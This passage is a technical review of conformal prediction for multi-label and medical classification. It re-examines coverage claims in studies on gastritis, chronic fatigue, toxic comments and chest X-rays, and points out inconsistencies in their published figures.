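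The chronic gastritis data came from 709 outpatients in Shanghai, whom doctors had sorted into five subtypes used in traditional Chinese medicine, based on 55 symptoms. The smallest subtype had 77 patients and the largest 240. Coverage in the five classes was between 88.7% and 92.1% at 90% confidence, and between 77.8% and 82.3% at 80%. These results support using separate p-values for each class when a rare class matters, although the paper gives no table of set sizes to show how much this enlarges the prediction sets.

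### A possible cause of the low coverage

The shortfalls may come from the steps of the published algorithm, though this is an inference that Yang and colleagues did not test. For each candidate label, the program grows a forest on the training cases alone, then runs the new case through the finished trees and calculates all the proximities. Yang and colleagues justify the score by noting that the order of the cases doesn't affect the proximities. But the coverage theorem also requires the program to treat the new case like the old ones, and it doesn't, because it leaves the new case out when growing the forest.

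*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) gives two ways to treat old and new cases alike when a score depends on the other cases. The program can leave out each old case when scoring it, or it can include the new case. Yang and colleagues' algorithm does neither. It uses each training case to grow about 632 of the 1,000 trees but doesn't use the new case to grow any.

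The difference matters because the trees keep splitting until each leaf contains training cases of only one class. A training patient who has liver disease but healthy-looking blood tests is therefore separated from the healthy patients in every tree that trained on both. The trees were not trained on a new patient with the same results, who will often land in a leaf with healthy patients. This lowers the new patient's proximity to others with the disease, so the score for the correct label is too high, its p-value is too low, and the program rejects it too often. The effect should be largest on noisy data, where the trees have the most exceptions to fit, and Yang and colleagues describe the liver data as poor in quality.

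Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, provide independent evidence that ordinary proximities exaggerate the separation between classes among training cases. When they used the proximities to predict each case's label from its neighbours in the sonar data, the error rate for training cases was about 2.4%, compared with the forest's out-of-bag error rate of 16.9%. On new cases, the error rates of the proximity predictions and the forest differed by only 2.4 percentage points. Their alternative measure of proximity uses only the trees trained without the case in question, and it reproduces the forest's out-of-bag predictions.

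But the explanation doesn't fit all of Yang and colleagues' results. Coverage on the sonar data was close to the target despite the exaggerated separation. Coverage on the liver data was almost right at 95% confidence, where rejecting true labels too often should also have lowered it. The class-conditional version uses the same outlier measure, yet its coverage was good on both medical data sets.

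Reporting errors are another possibility. On the Pima data, coverage rises from 81% to 82% as the confidence level falls from 85% to 80%, which can't happen if both figures use the same p-values. The liver figures are also hard to reconcile. When forced to choose one label, the forest was wrong for 34% of patients. At 95% confidence, only 6% of the sets omitted the true label, so at least 28% of patients must have had both labels in the set with the wrong one ranked higher. But at most 33% had both labels, so the forest's first choice would have been wrong for about 85% of them, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

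Rerunning the liver data with the new case included in the forest, as Devetyarov and Nouretdinov did, would show whether the missing symmetry is the cause. They report that their predictors were valid and illustrate this with a graph for one data set, but they give no table of coverage. Until someone reruns the liver data this way, the 2009 results support using forests as a source of scores but not the claim of exact calibration.

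### Four classifiers with the same coverage

In *Novel nested conformal prediction analysis to unravel complexity in patient subtyping*, Maldera, Masseroli and Cascianelli (2026) kept the calibration cases out of training. They classified 1,053 breast tumours into five molecular subtypes, taking the subtype assigned by PAM50, a standard 50-gene method, as the correct label. In each of ten runs, they trained four classifiers on 40% of the tumours. They then split the rest in half 20 different ways, using 316 tumours for calibration and 316 to measure coverage at a 95% target.

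| Classifier | Accuracy with one label | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.1% | 95.71% |
| Support vector machine | 86.8% | 95.64% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 86.1% | 95.59% |
| Random forest | 85.4% | 95.51% |

The forest was the least accurate of the four classifiers, but its coverage was practically the same as the others', as the theorem predicts. Each classifier's coverage varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 1.4 or 1.5 percentage points. Simple random splits of this size would give about 1.7 by chance, but Maldera and colleagues kept the mix of subtypes equal across their splits, which reduces the variation.

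Logistic regression gave a single subtype more often than the other classifiers did, but its set sizes also varied most between splits, and it sometimes listed all five subtypes. The forest and the boosted trees more often gave three or more subtypes for HER2-enriched tumours, even those that PAM50 had classified clearly. A doctor choosing among these classifiers would therefore learn little from their coverage and should compare their sets, especially for the subtypes that affect treatment.

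Maldera and colleagues go further and treat a set with two subtypes as a multi-label description of a mixed tumour. They argue that at least some of these tumours must be truly mixed, because the classifiers largely agreed on which ones needed more than one label. This agreement is weak evidence, because all four classifiers learned from the same tumours and the same selected genes, and all four could give more than one label to a tumour of one subtype with an unclear gene profile. The guarantee also covers only the single PAM50 label, so a set containing Luminal A and Luminal B lists two candidates for that label, like {cholecystitis, dyspepsia} in the abdominal pain example. To show that a tumour contains both subtypes, researchers would need separate evidence, such as an analysis of its individual cells.

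## Benchmark comparisons of multi-label methods

Researchers have mostly tested multi-label conformal methods on a few public data sets, none of them clinical. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes two of these, Emotions and Yeast. Emotions contains 593 music clips, each labeled with one or more of six moods, with an average of about two. Yeast contains 2,417 genes, each labeled with one or more of 14 functions, with an average of about four. A third data set, Scene, contains 2,407 photographs with six landscape labels.

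Randomly splitting a data set makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable. The coverage theorem then applies, so coverage clearly below the target level points to a mistake in the method or the code. Benchmarks are more informative about the size of the prediction sets and the computation they require than about coverage.

### Whole combinations on Scene and Yeast

Papadopoulos (2022), in *A Cross-Conformal Predictor for Multi-label Classification*, a paper first published in 2014, combined label powerset with cross-conformal prediction. He divided the training cases into folds of about 100, 12 for Scene and 15 for Yeast. For each fold, he trained a neural network on the other folds and scored the held-out cases. Every network also scores each new case, and the p-value pools the comparisons from all the folds. One version of the score includes the penalty for unseen pairs of labels.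 It gave these results on 1,196 test photographs and 917 test genes:

| Data set | Confidence | Sets without the true combination | Size of the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 95% | 3.6% | 3 to 8 combinations for 83% of photographs |
| Scene | 90% | 9.3% | 1 to 4 combinations for 96% |
| Scene | 80% | 21.0% | 1 combination for 63% |
| Yeast | 95% | 4.8% | more than 2,048 combinations for 81% of genes |
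| Yeast | 90% | 9.6% | more than 1,024 combinations for 85% |
| Yeast | 80% | 20.0% | at most 1,024 combinations for 85% |

All six error rates are below the target or within sampling error of it. The penalty hardly changed them, but it made the prediction sets smaller. At 95% confidence, the share of genes with more than 4,096 label combinations in their sets fell from 49% to 24%. Papadopoulos calls the Yeast sets quite informative for such a hard task because 1,024 combinations are only a sixteenth of the possibilities, but a list of that length is still too long for anyone to read.

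Papadopoulos also points out that the validity of cross-conformal prediction was only an empirical finding, as it was in *Cross-conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012), which introduced the method. A short argument gives a weaker guarantee. The pooled p-value is nearly the average of the folds' separate p-values, each of which is valid. Each fold with p-value p can be given a score of 2 − p/α, or zero if this is negative. If the average p-value is at most α, the average score is at least 1. But each score has an expected value of at most 2α, so by Markov's inequality the average score reaches 1 with probability at most 2α. The pooled p-value can be up to one percentage point below the average, so Papadopoulos's 95% sets have a guaranteed coverage of about 88%. The measured coverage was much higher.

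In *Incorporating Structural Penalties in Multi-label Conformal Prediction*, Katsios and Papadopoulos (2025) added penalties to the score from their earlier paper, *Multi-label Conformal Prediction with a Mahalanobis Distance Nonconformity Measure* (2024). The earlier score takes into account which labels the classifier tends to get wrong together. The new penalties apply to label combinations that differ from those already observed, either in their labels or in how many labels they have. They made the prediction sets 30% smaller on average on the Emotions, Yeast and PlantPseAAC data sets. The comparison is fair because only the score changes. However, a set of 3,000 combinations would still contain 2,100 after a 30% cut.

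### Random groups of labels

The random-groups method, known as RAkEL, avoids handling all the combinations at once. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random group of three labels, and repeat until there are twice as many groups as labels. (These are the default settings in RDocumentation's *rakel*, which describes a version for the R language.)
2. Within each group, treat every combination of the three labels as one class, which gives eight classes.
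3. Train a separate classifier for each group.
4. For a new case, let each classifier choose a combination, which counts as a yes or no vote on each of its three labels.
5. Assign every label that gets "yes" from more than half of its groups.

With 14 labels there are 28 groups, and each label belongs to six of them on average. The classifiers have 28 × 8 = 224 classes in total, compared with 16,384 for ordinary label powerset.

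*CP-RAkEL* (2017) replaces each group's classifier with a split conformal predictor based on a random forest, then aggregates the groups' predictions. On six benchmark data sets, the separate groups' predictors were well calibrated, and conformal prediction significantly improved the random-groups method's performance. According to the paper, however, the combined method is not valid.

The guarantee fails because each group's p-value limits only that group's errors. Suppose pneumonia belongs to six groups and each wrongly rejects the true answer for 5% of patients. If one rejection is enough to exclude pneumonia, the error rate can reach 30%. Voting for the best-fitting combinations guarantees no particular error rate. Averaging the p-values is safer because, by the argument above, the error rate is at most twice the nominal level however the groups depend on one another. A developer could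 therefore exclude a label only when its average p-value is at most α/2, although this would probably make the sets large.

A simpler repair is to treat the collection of groups as one classifier and calibrate its final scores on cases that no group has used. The standard coverage theorem then applies. Another option is to divide the permitted error among the predictors before combining their sets. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) tested this kind of approach on three data sets with numeric outcomes. With a 90% target, the version with the smallest sets had coverage of 90.2% to 92.0%.

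### Binary relevance against label powerset

*A Comparison of Three Implementations of Multi-Label Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2015) compared binary relevance, label powerset and a method that copies each case once per label. All three were calibrated on the benchmark data, and binary relevance had the best efficiency and needed the least computation.

Tyagi and Guo found that binary relevance gave larger prediction sets than label powerset restricted to the observed label combinations, both in a simulation and on the Scene dataset. On Yeast, it gave smaller sets than the version of label powerset that adds every unseen combination. The simulation had 10,000 cases with two inputs and five labels. Having one label made the later ones more likely, so only 16 of the 32 possible combinations occurred. The classifier was naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent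 within each class. They repeated the test 50 times at ten error levels between 2% and 35%, and every method reached its target coverage.

The two studies may disagree because they set different correctness requirements for binary relevance. Tyagi and Guo required it to get the whole label set right, so they divided the error level among the labels. Binary relevance looks much more efficient if each label only has to meet its own target.

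Tyagi and Guo's tree method exceeded its target coverage when it divided the error level equally among the layers, and came close to the target after tuning. The tuned version also had smaller prediction sets, but in the simulation it had 3,000 training cases and the untuned version had 2,000, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. The paper reports no running times. Lenc, Martínek and colleagues (2023) developed a faster version of label powerset for texts with many labels and tested it on two English data sets and one Czech one.

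### Toxic comments and rare labels

Örnbratt (2025), in *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification*, tested binary relevance on 159,571 Wikipedia comments. The dataset had six labels for kinds of toxicity, and he added a seventh, "non-toxic", for comments with none of them. His classifier was BERT, a language model he trained further on some of the comments. He set each label's threshold using only calibration comments that had the label, and counted a prediction as correct if it included every true label.

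In the thesis's graphs, coverage stayed close to the target at error levels from 0.1% to 50%. The published version, *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025), concludes that the method maintains valid marginal coverage. But about 90% of the comments have "non-toxic" as their only label, so the curve mostly tests a single threshold. If coverage were 95% for non-toxic comments and 80% for toxic ones, the overall figure would be 93.5%.

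Rare labels were a problem even with this much data. When Örnbratt used 15% of the comments for calibration, only 62 of those comments contained threats. He used the cruder of the two bounds for a single calibration set, which adds 15.5 percentage points to the error level for that many cases, so the guaranteed miss rate for threats can't go below 15.5%. Using 60% of the comments for calibration raised the number of threats to 289, which should reduce the correction to 7.2 points, although the thesis's table repeats the 15.5-point figure. However, the classifier was then less well trained, and its lists were 0.2 labels longer on average at the 1% error level.

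Örnbratt treats an empty list as a useful abstention, because a system could pass the comment to a human reviewer. This is sensible, but every comment in his data has at least one label, so each empty list also misses at least one correct label.

### Ensembles of conformal predictors

Chatzipapadopoulou (2025), in *Ensemble Learning in Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Label Prediction*, calibrated several classifiers separately and then combined their outputs by voting, by averaging or with a further classifier. She set a coverage target of 90% and measured coverage as the average share of a case's true labels that the prediction set contained.

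| Data set | Method | Coverage | Average list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, 6 labels | One neural network | 86.4% | 4.0 labels |
| Emotions | Ensemble | 86.4% | 3.2 |
| Yeast, 14 labels | One neural network | 90.6% | 10.6 |
| Yeast | Ensemble | 91.0% | 10.4 |
| MS COCO, 80 labels | One logistic regression | 91.0% | 8.6 |
| MS COCO | Five kinds of vote-weighted model or fewer | 88.7% | 7.2 |

The method in the last row combined the votes of three or five different models, giving a model's vote on a label more weight if the model had done well on that label.

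Chatzipapadopoulou concludes that ensembles give shorter lists while keeping valid coverage. On Emotions, coverage was below the target for both methods, probably because a fifth of 593 clips leaves only about 37 calibration clips per mood. On MS COCO, the shorter lists came with lower coverage, so the comparison overstates the ensemble's advantage. A cleaner test in the same thesis varied only the number of logistic regressions. One model listed 7.39 labels with 89.1% coverage, and five listed 7.23 with 89.6%, a small but real gain. Calibration and prediction took about 16 minutes for one model and 22 for five.

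The thesis also derives a lower bound on the coverage of a majority vote, assuming that the models make independent errors. Under this assumption, a majority vote of three models with 90% coverage each would have at least 97.2% coverage. On MS COCO, the majority vote included a true label only 88.7% of the time, averaged over labels, so the independence assumption fails. Without it, the guaranteed coverage is only 85% for three such models and 83% for five.

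### Accuracy is not validity

Subset accuracy and Hamming loss evaluate a single predicted label combination per case. Subset accuracy is the share of cases where that combination exactly matches the true one, and Hamming loss is the share of all case-label pairs predicted incorrectly. Validity means that prediction sets miss the true combination no more often than the user specified. On Yeast, Papadopoulos's classifier had a subset accuracy of only 18% and got nearly three of the 14 labels wrong per gene, yet his 95% prediction sets contained the true combination 95.2% of the time. On Scene, subset accuracy was 68% and coverage was 96.4%. The prediction sets were much smaller on Scene, so accuracy gives some indication of efficiency.

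High accuracy doesn't show that a method is valid. BERT's subset accuracy on the toxic comments was about 92%, but labeling every comment non-toxic would give about 90%. Its accuracy on the threat label was 99.7%, the same as if it had never predicted a threat.

Subset accuracy can improve much more than Hamming loss even on the same predictions. On Scene, Papadopoulos's method raised subset accuracy from the original network's 55% to 68%, while Hamming loss fell only from 9.6% to 9.3%. This is probably because the network could leave a photograph without any label, whereas his method had to choose at least one. For a photograph with one true label, predicting no labels gives one error, while predicting a single label gives either none or two. If that single label is right half the time, Hamming loss stays the same and subset accuracy rises.

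Choosing an error level to maximise accuracy can also reduce coverage. When Chatzipapadopoulou raised the error level on MS COCO from 1% to 20%, the macro-F1 score, which balances missed and false labels, rose from 0.28 to 0.67. Coverage fell from 98.8% to 78.9%, as expected. A developer who considered only the F1 score would therefore choose the setting that misses the most true labels.

### Different guarantees need different scales

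At 90% confidence on Yeast, Chatzipapadopoulou's lists contained about ten functions, and most of Papadopoulos's sets contained more than 1,024 combinations. A list of ten functions has 1,024 possible subsets, so the lists leave about as much undecided as the sets. The lists also meet an easier standard, because they only have to contain 90% of the true functions on average. If every gene had four functions, the lists could omit one of them for 40% of the genes and still meet that standard. Each of Papadopoulos's sets counts as correct only if it contains the gene's exact combination of functions.

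Ledaguenel and colleagues describe another standard, which counts the labels that differ between the true combination and the nearest one in the set. Even studies that use the same standard may not be comparable. On the Scene dataset, Papadopoulos considered all 63 non-empty combinations, while Tyagi and Guo kept only the eight common ones, so a set of four combinations rules out 59 in the first study and four in the second. A fair ranking would compare set sizes at equal measured coverage, using the same cases, candidate combinations and definition of a miss.

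Ranking methods by average coverage can hide poor coverage on uncertain cases. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports a single-label test in which two versions of a standard method had an overall coverage of 93.2%. Each version gave more than one label for only 10 of 17,778 images, and these sets included the correct label for six images in one version and four in the other. Ten images are a small sample, but they are the ones the method marked as uncertain.

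Random splits also hide changes over time. Örnbratt warns that a phrase can acquire a toxic meaning after calibration, and that annotators may change what they count as toxic. A random split mixes old and new comments in both the calibration and test sets, so coverage can look right on the benchmark and still fall on comments written later.

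## The chronic fatigue study of 2014, re-examined

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2014) developed one of the earliest multi-label conformal predictors in *Reliable Multi-Label Learning via Conformal Predictor and Random Forest for Syndrome Differentiation*. They combined a random forest with conformal prediction to diagnose people with chronic fatigue. They knew of no earlier use of conformal prediction on multi-label data, although Papadopoulos published his method for whole combinations of labels in the same year. They reported that the forest found exactly the right diagnoses for up to 99.59% of people and that its confidence levels were valid. However, several of the published figures are inconsistent with each other, and the diagnoses seem to have been computed from the same symptoms that the forest used to predict them.

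### The survey

Traditional Chinese medicine describes a patient's condition using syndrome factors, several of which can apply at once. The study used four: spleen deficiency, heart deficiency, liver stagnation and qi deficiency (in this tradition, qi is the body's vital energy). The doctor chooses a treatment based on the factors found.

The data came from a survey of doctors, nurses and teachers in southern Fujian, China, between August 2007 and December 2008. They cover 736 people whose fatigue had lasted or kept returning for more than six months. Each record contains 95 symptoms, from poor appetite to the feel of the pulse, and the factors that apply to that person.

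An earlier paper in Chinese, *Selection of Specific Symptoms of TCM syndromes of Chronic Fatigue* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2010), gives more detail about what is almost certainly the same survey. It reports the same dates, region, occupations and four factors, and Hong is also an author of the 2014 study. It lists 19 important symptoms by number, and 18 of them have the same number in the 2014 list. However, it includes 782 people instead of 736. Of the 782, 388 had spleen deficiency, 354 had heart deficiency, 342 had liver stagnation and 293 had qi deficiency. Everyone had at least one factor, and the average was 1.76.

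### One copy of a patient for each label

The 2014 method extends the single-label forest predictor that Yang and colleagues had tested five years earlier. It works as follows:

1. Copy each training patient once per label. The paper's example is a patient with spleen deficiency, liver stagnation and qi deficiency, who becomes three cases with identical symptoms and one label each.
2. Grow a forest of 1,000 trees and calculate the proximities between cases.
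3. Give the new patient each of the four labels in turn. The score is the proximity ratio described earlier (proximity to cases with other labels, divided by proximity to cases with the proposed label), using the K closest cases of each kind.
4. Calculate a conformal p-value for each label.
5. List every label whose p-value is above the error level α.

Copying each patient once per factor lets a developer use any single-label classifier, but it distorts the data. A patient with four factors counts four times, and a patient with none is left out of the training set. The classifier also gets contradictory examples, because the same symptoms appear under several labels that it treats as mutually exclusive. Wang and colleagues called this approach "instance reproduction" in their 2015 comparison.

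The 2014 study defines calibration by whether the predicted set contains every true label, so the chance of omitting any of them should be at most α. The fifth step doesn't ensure this even if every p-value is valid, because it tests each label at the full error level. At 80% confidence, a patient with three factors could have up to a 60% chance of an incomplete list. The valid constructions described earlier avoid this by dividing the error level among the labels or by giving each patient a single score.

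### The reported results

Wang and colleagues tested the method by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each patient in turn is the test case and all the others are the training data. They compared the forest with two other conformal predictors, one based on naive Bayes and one on nearest neighbours. The last rival, ML-KNN, is an ordinary multi-label method that estimates each label's probability from a patient's nearest neighbours. These are the results for K = 5:

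| Method | Exact matches at 99% | At 90% | At 80% | Hamming loss at 99% | At 90% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, random forest | 94% | 97% | 98% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Conformal, naive Bayes | 4% | 24% | 26% | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Conformal, nearest neighbours | 10% | 33% | 38% | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| ML-KNN | 72% | 72% | 73% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With K = 1, the forest's subset accuracy (the share of exact matches) was even higher, at 0.9959 for every confidence level above about 82%. Wang and colleagues consider this stability an important advantage, because users would not have to choose a threshold carefully.

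The comparison with ML-KNN is not quite fair. For ML-KNN, the percentages in the table are cut-offs for a label's probability, so raising them shortens the list of predicted labels, whereas raising a conformal predictor's confidence level lengthens it. With K = 1, ML-KNN did better than the forest at thresholds below 0.75, but its best result in the paper's tables, 82% exact matches, is well below the forest's best.

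The following checks are calculations from the published text. They can reveal contradictions but not always their cause. Wang and colleagues published their data and R code with the paper, so rerunning the code could settle most of the open questions.

### Subset accuracy and Hamming loss disagree

A subset accuracy of 0.9959 means 733 of the 736 people had exactly the right labels. The other three can have at most four errors each, or 12 in total. With four labels per person, there are 2,944 decisions, so the Hamming loss can't exceed 12/2,944, or 0.0041. For the same settings, the paper reports a Hamming loss of 0.01698, about four times that maximum.

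The reported loss corresponds to 50 errors, which would affect at least 13 people, so subset accuracy could be no higher than 98.2%. The loss and the headline subset accuracy probably come from different runs or settings. If 50 people had one error each, subset accuracy would be 93.2%, close to the 93% the paper reports for K = 9 and K = 11 at 99% confidence. The forest would be very accurate in either case, but the headline figure would be too high.

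Other entries have similar problems:

- With K = 11 at 90% confidence, the forest has a Hamming loss of 0.901 and 97% exact matches. This is probably a misprint for 0.01.
- Naive Bayes doesn't use neighbours, so K should not affect it. Yet its Hamming loss at 90% confidence falls from 0.47 to 0.31 as K rises from 5 to 11, while its subset accuracy stays at 24%.
- The paper's "coverage" is the ranking measure of that name, which counts how far down the ranked labels one must go to find all the true ones. The order of the p-values does not depend on the confidence level, so this measure shouldn't either. For the nearest-neighbour predictor with K = 5, it falls from 2.20 at 99% confidence to 1.78 at 80%. Wang and colleagues may have calculated it after applying the threshold.

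### Too few true labels are dropped

At 80% confidence, a test using valid p-values without ties rejects a given true label about one time in five. The predicted list should therefore be exactly right for at most about 80% of patients, whether they have one factor or several. That would be about 589 of the 736 people, whereas the reported 98% to 99% would be between 720 and 730.

Wang and colleagues call this conservative calibration and treat it as an advantage of the method. The forest satisfies their definition here, since an exact match omits nothing. But conformal prediction without ties should not exceed its target by so much. The coverage theorem limits the excess to 1/(n + 1), which is about a tenth of a percentage point for a study of this size.

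The steadiness of the results across confidence levels also suggests a problem. If the lists stay the same from 82% confidence to 99%, almost no p-value can lie between 0.01 and 0.18. At the 2010 rate of 1.76 factors per person, the 736 people have about 1,300 true labels. If the p-values were valid, about 17% of these labels, or 220, would have p-values in that range.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because leave-one-out testing allows little random variation. If each patient had only one label and the program treated all cases alike, each test would return one patient to the other 735 with the correct label, so the program would score the same 736 cases every time. A patient's p-value would be their rank divided by 736. Apart from the randomness in growing the trees, exactly 147 patients would have a p-value of 0.2 or less.

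The copies are one possible cause. Suppose a training patient has spleen deficiency and qi deficiency, and K = 1. The patient's two copies have the same symptoms, so they end in the same leaf of every tree and their proximity is 1. If the most similar other patient has the same two factors and a proximity of 0.4, the score of the spleen copy is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

A new patient with the same symptoms and factors has no copies in the training data. The most similar training patient again has a proximity of 0.4 and appears under both labels, so the score for spleen deficiency is 0.4/0.4 = 1. The new patient appears to fit much better than an identical training patient. This difference breaks exchangeability and makes the p-value too high, so the program rarely drops a true label. By the 2010 counts, at least 57% of all copies belong to people with two or more factors.

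However, high training scores also keep false labels on the list. If the nearest case of heart deficiency has a proximity of 0.2, this false label scores 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the new patient, which is still below 2.5. The copies should therefore produce long lists with many false labels, but the forest's lists were almost always exactly right. So although the copies can explain why the lists included the true labels, they can't explain the absence of false ones.

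Ties are another possible explanation, because ordinary p-values count them in full. A case that never shares a leaf with a case of another label scores exactly 0, so many true labels could tie at 0 and get high p-values. But a training patient with two or more factors can't score 0, because each copy of that patient always shares its leaves with the other copies. For much of the data, ties would therefore have to arise in some other way.

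A leak from the test data into the training data would explain both effects. If the tested patient's own copies stayed in the training set, spleen deficiency, a true label, would score 1/1 = 1, because the training set would contain an identical case with that label. Heart deficiency would score 1/0.2 = 5. The typical training copy, at 2.5, lies between them, so the program would keep the true label and reject the false one over a wide range of confidence levels, as reported. The published algorithm doesn't have this flaw, because it sets the test patient aside before making any copies, so one would have to inspect the code to tell whether a leak occurred. The 2009 forest method may have left the new case out when growing the trees, but that problem can't be the cause here, because it would lower the p-values of true labels.

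The program could easily remove the copies' effect by ignoring a patient's own copies when it looks for similar cases. It would still need a single score per patient to guarantee containment.

### What the calibration graph may have measured

The paper's calibration graph compares the three conformal predictors with K = 1. Wang and colleagues report that the forest's accuracy was well above the stated confidence and that the other two were poorly calibrated. They suggest this is because calibration is not guaranteed in the batch setting. They are right about containment, because the method tests each label separately. But the coverage theorem for a single label holds on average in the batch setting, whichever classifier provides the scores.

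The Hamming losses suggest a different explanation. At 99% confidence and K = 5, the nearest-neighbour predictor had a loss of 0.51, or about two errors per person. Listing all four factors for everyone would give a loss of 0.56 if the factors were as common as in the 2010 data. If the nearest-neighbour predictor omitted no true factors, it listed an average of 3.8 of the four, and lists that long almost always satisfy containment.

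Hamming loss alone can't prove that the program listed nearly every label, because it doesn't distinguish omitted labels from false ones. But the results at 80% confidence support this. Lowering the confidence can only remove labels, and it reduced the loss to 0.31, so the program removed many more false labels than true ones. At 99% confidence, naive Bayes had the same loss as the program, so it probably listed nearly every label too.

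The graph may therefore show exact matches, even though the paper defines calibration by containment. At 99% confidence, the nearest-neighbour predictor had only 10% exact matches and naive Bayes 4%, which would look like very poor calibration. The forest's 99.59% with K = 1 would be above the target at almost every confidence level, as it is in the graph. If so, the other two predictors may have been valid but inefficient, and the graph compares the predictors' precision instead of their reliability.

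### Labels computed from symptoms

According to the 2014 paper, the level of each factor comes from the combined frequencies of its related symptoms, with a reference work giving each symptom's contribution. Hong and colleagues print the rules they used in 2010:

| Factor | Rule |
|---|---|
| Spleen deficiency | At least three of: poor appetite; bloating after meals or in the afternoon; abnormal stools; sallow complexion; thinness |
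| Heart deficiency | Palpitations or chest tightness, and at least one of: insomnia or many dreams; forgetfulness; a thin and weak or irregular pulse |
| Liver stagnation | At least three of: distending or moving pain in the chest, sides or lower abdomen; sighing, belching or acid reflux; irritability or low mood; insomnia with many dreams; bitter taste, dry throat or a lump in the throat; string-like pulse |
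| Qi deficiency | At least three of: shortness of breath; tiredness; reluctance to speak; unprovoked sweating; swollen or tooth-marked tongue; feeble pulse |

Nearly all of these items are among the 95 symptoms given to the forest. Someone with a poor appetite, bloating and a sallow complexion has spleen deficiency by definition, so the forest only has to learn a count of symptoms. If the 2014 labels used weights instead of these counts, the forest still had to recover a formula from the formula's inputs.

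In the 2010 results, the forest directly recovered the rules. Hong and colleagues used random forests to find the most important symptoms for each factor, and presented them as its characteristic symptoms. All 19 of these symptoms appear in the rule for the corresponding factor. For spleen deficiency, they were bloating, poor appetite, sallow complexion, loose stools and thinness, which are the five items in the rule.

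Forests trained on half the data, with only these symptoms, predicted each factor correctly 94% to 96% of the time. The task was easier for the 2014 forest because it was trained on all the symptoms and nearly all the patients. Even so, predicting all four factors correctly for 99.59% of people is a very large improvement on 94.26% for qi deficiency alone.

Doctors' diagnoses would be a harder test. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Multilabel Learning Using the Relevant Feature for Each Label*, studied 919 patients with chronic gastritis from several Shanghai hospitals. Three senior doctors diagnosed each patient using written standards, and the study included a case only when at least two of them agreed. The best of six methods had a Hamming loss of 0.142 over six common syndromes, about eight times the 0.01698 in the chronic fatigue study. The disease and the methods differ,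 so the labels may account for only part of this gap. But a doctor's judgement can depend on things the questionnaire doesn't record, which makes it harder to predict than the output of a formula.

### Clinical value

Wang and colleagues propose the program for home use, to let people with chronic fatigue manage their health and to reduce the burden on hospitals. If the labels came from rules like those of 2010, a short program that applies the rules would give the same answers without training data or errors. A forest might still be useful when some symptoms are missing, but the study didn't test this.

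Home use would also differ from the 2010 survey, in which trained interviewers recorded the 16 items (of 95) that describe the tongue or pulse. Most people can't judge whether their own pulse is "string-like". The survey also required a recent medical examination, including blood tests and a chest X-ray, to exclude other diseases that could explain the fatigue. Someone at home with undiagnosed anaemia could enter the same symptoms and get a list of syndrome factors with a high confidence level. Everyone in the 2010 data also had at least one of the four factors, and the copying method could not have learned from a person with none even if the data had included one.

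The study also did not test the forest on anyone outside the survey. Doctors and nurses made up 58% of the participants in 2010, and the researchers recruited participants by sampling whole departments of schools and hospitals. When leave-one-out testing removes one nurse, her colleagues from the same ward can remain in the training data. A stricter test would hold back entire hospitals and use diagnoses made by doctors who had not seen the questionnaire scores. Even a good result on that test would show only that the program agrees with practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine. To find out whether its diagnoses help people with chronic fatigue, researchers would have to compare how patients fare with and without them.

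## Studies on stored clinical records, images and text

More recent studies use larger archives than the chronic fatigue survey, with labels from radiologists, cardiologists, hospital coders or other programs. Most come close to their target coverage, as expected when the calibration and test cases come from the same archive. However, "coverage" can mean a correct yes-or-no answer about one finding, the share of a patient's diagnoses that a list includes, or only that a drafted report resembles its X-ray.

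### Separate answers for each finding

A chest X-ray shows whether a patient's breathing tube, feeding tube or catheter in a large vein is in the right place. Hui (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays*, used a public collection of more than 30,000 images with 11 labels, such as "breathing tube abnormal" and "feeding tube borderline". The method is binary relevance, so each label gets the answer "present", "absent", both or neither. Hui set an error level of 1% for leaving out a true "present" on the seven labels that describe critical conditions, and 10% for everything else.

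On 2,958 test images, the answers included the truth 90.68% of the time overall and 99.29% of the time for critical conditions. About 76% of the answers were definite and 23% were "present or absent". Hui correctly describes these as per-label figures, which don't apply to whole images. If errors were independent, all eleven answers would include the truth for only 34% of images. Hui also reports a missed critical condition in 12 images, and 12 misses among about 1,690 critical findings would give the 99.29% figure. Because that figure pools seven conditions, the program could have missed a rare one much more than 1% of the time.

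The printed results for the standard method, which uses an error level of 10% throughout, can't be right. The reported coverage is 96.47%, but 9.24% of the sets are reported as empty. An empty set never contains the truth, so coverage could be at most 90.76%.

Hui's main safety result is that the program made no "high-risk mispredictions", meaning cases where a tube had a problem but the program called it normal and ruled out every problem with it. Hui concludes that the 12 misses all involved appropriate uncertainty. But no critical condition got an empty set, so the program must have answered "absent" in all 12 cases. The only reason they aren't counted as high-risk is that the program either left open a different problem with the same kind of tube or did not call the tube normal.

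This caution creates a lot of work for specialists, because the program sent them 90.4% of the images and cleared none automatically. It marked 281 images as urgent, but 1,523 had a critical condition, so at least four in five of the critical images were in the specialists' queue with the non-critical ones.

Elyassirad, Gheiji and colleagues (2026), in *CONRep*, applied the same method to ten findings on 3,001 chest X-rays that three radiologists had labelled. They used two vision-language models (programs trained on images together with text) and called definite answers "certain". At 95% confidence, the model MedGemma was certain about effusion for 66% of images but about fractures for only 7%. Among its certain answers on effusion, MedGemma had a 93% chance of ranking a random image with the finding above one without it, compared with 67% among its uncertain answers. For fractures, the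 difference was too small to rule out chance. Elyassirad and colleagues rightly conclude that conformal prediction doesn't repair a weak predictor, but they claim a coverage guarantee for each finding without reporting the coverage of any. They also set each finding's threshold by pooling patients who have it with patients who don't, so those who have it get no separate coverage guarantee.

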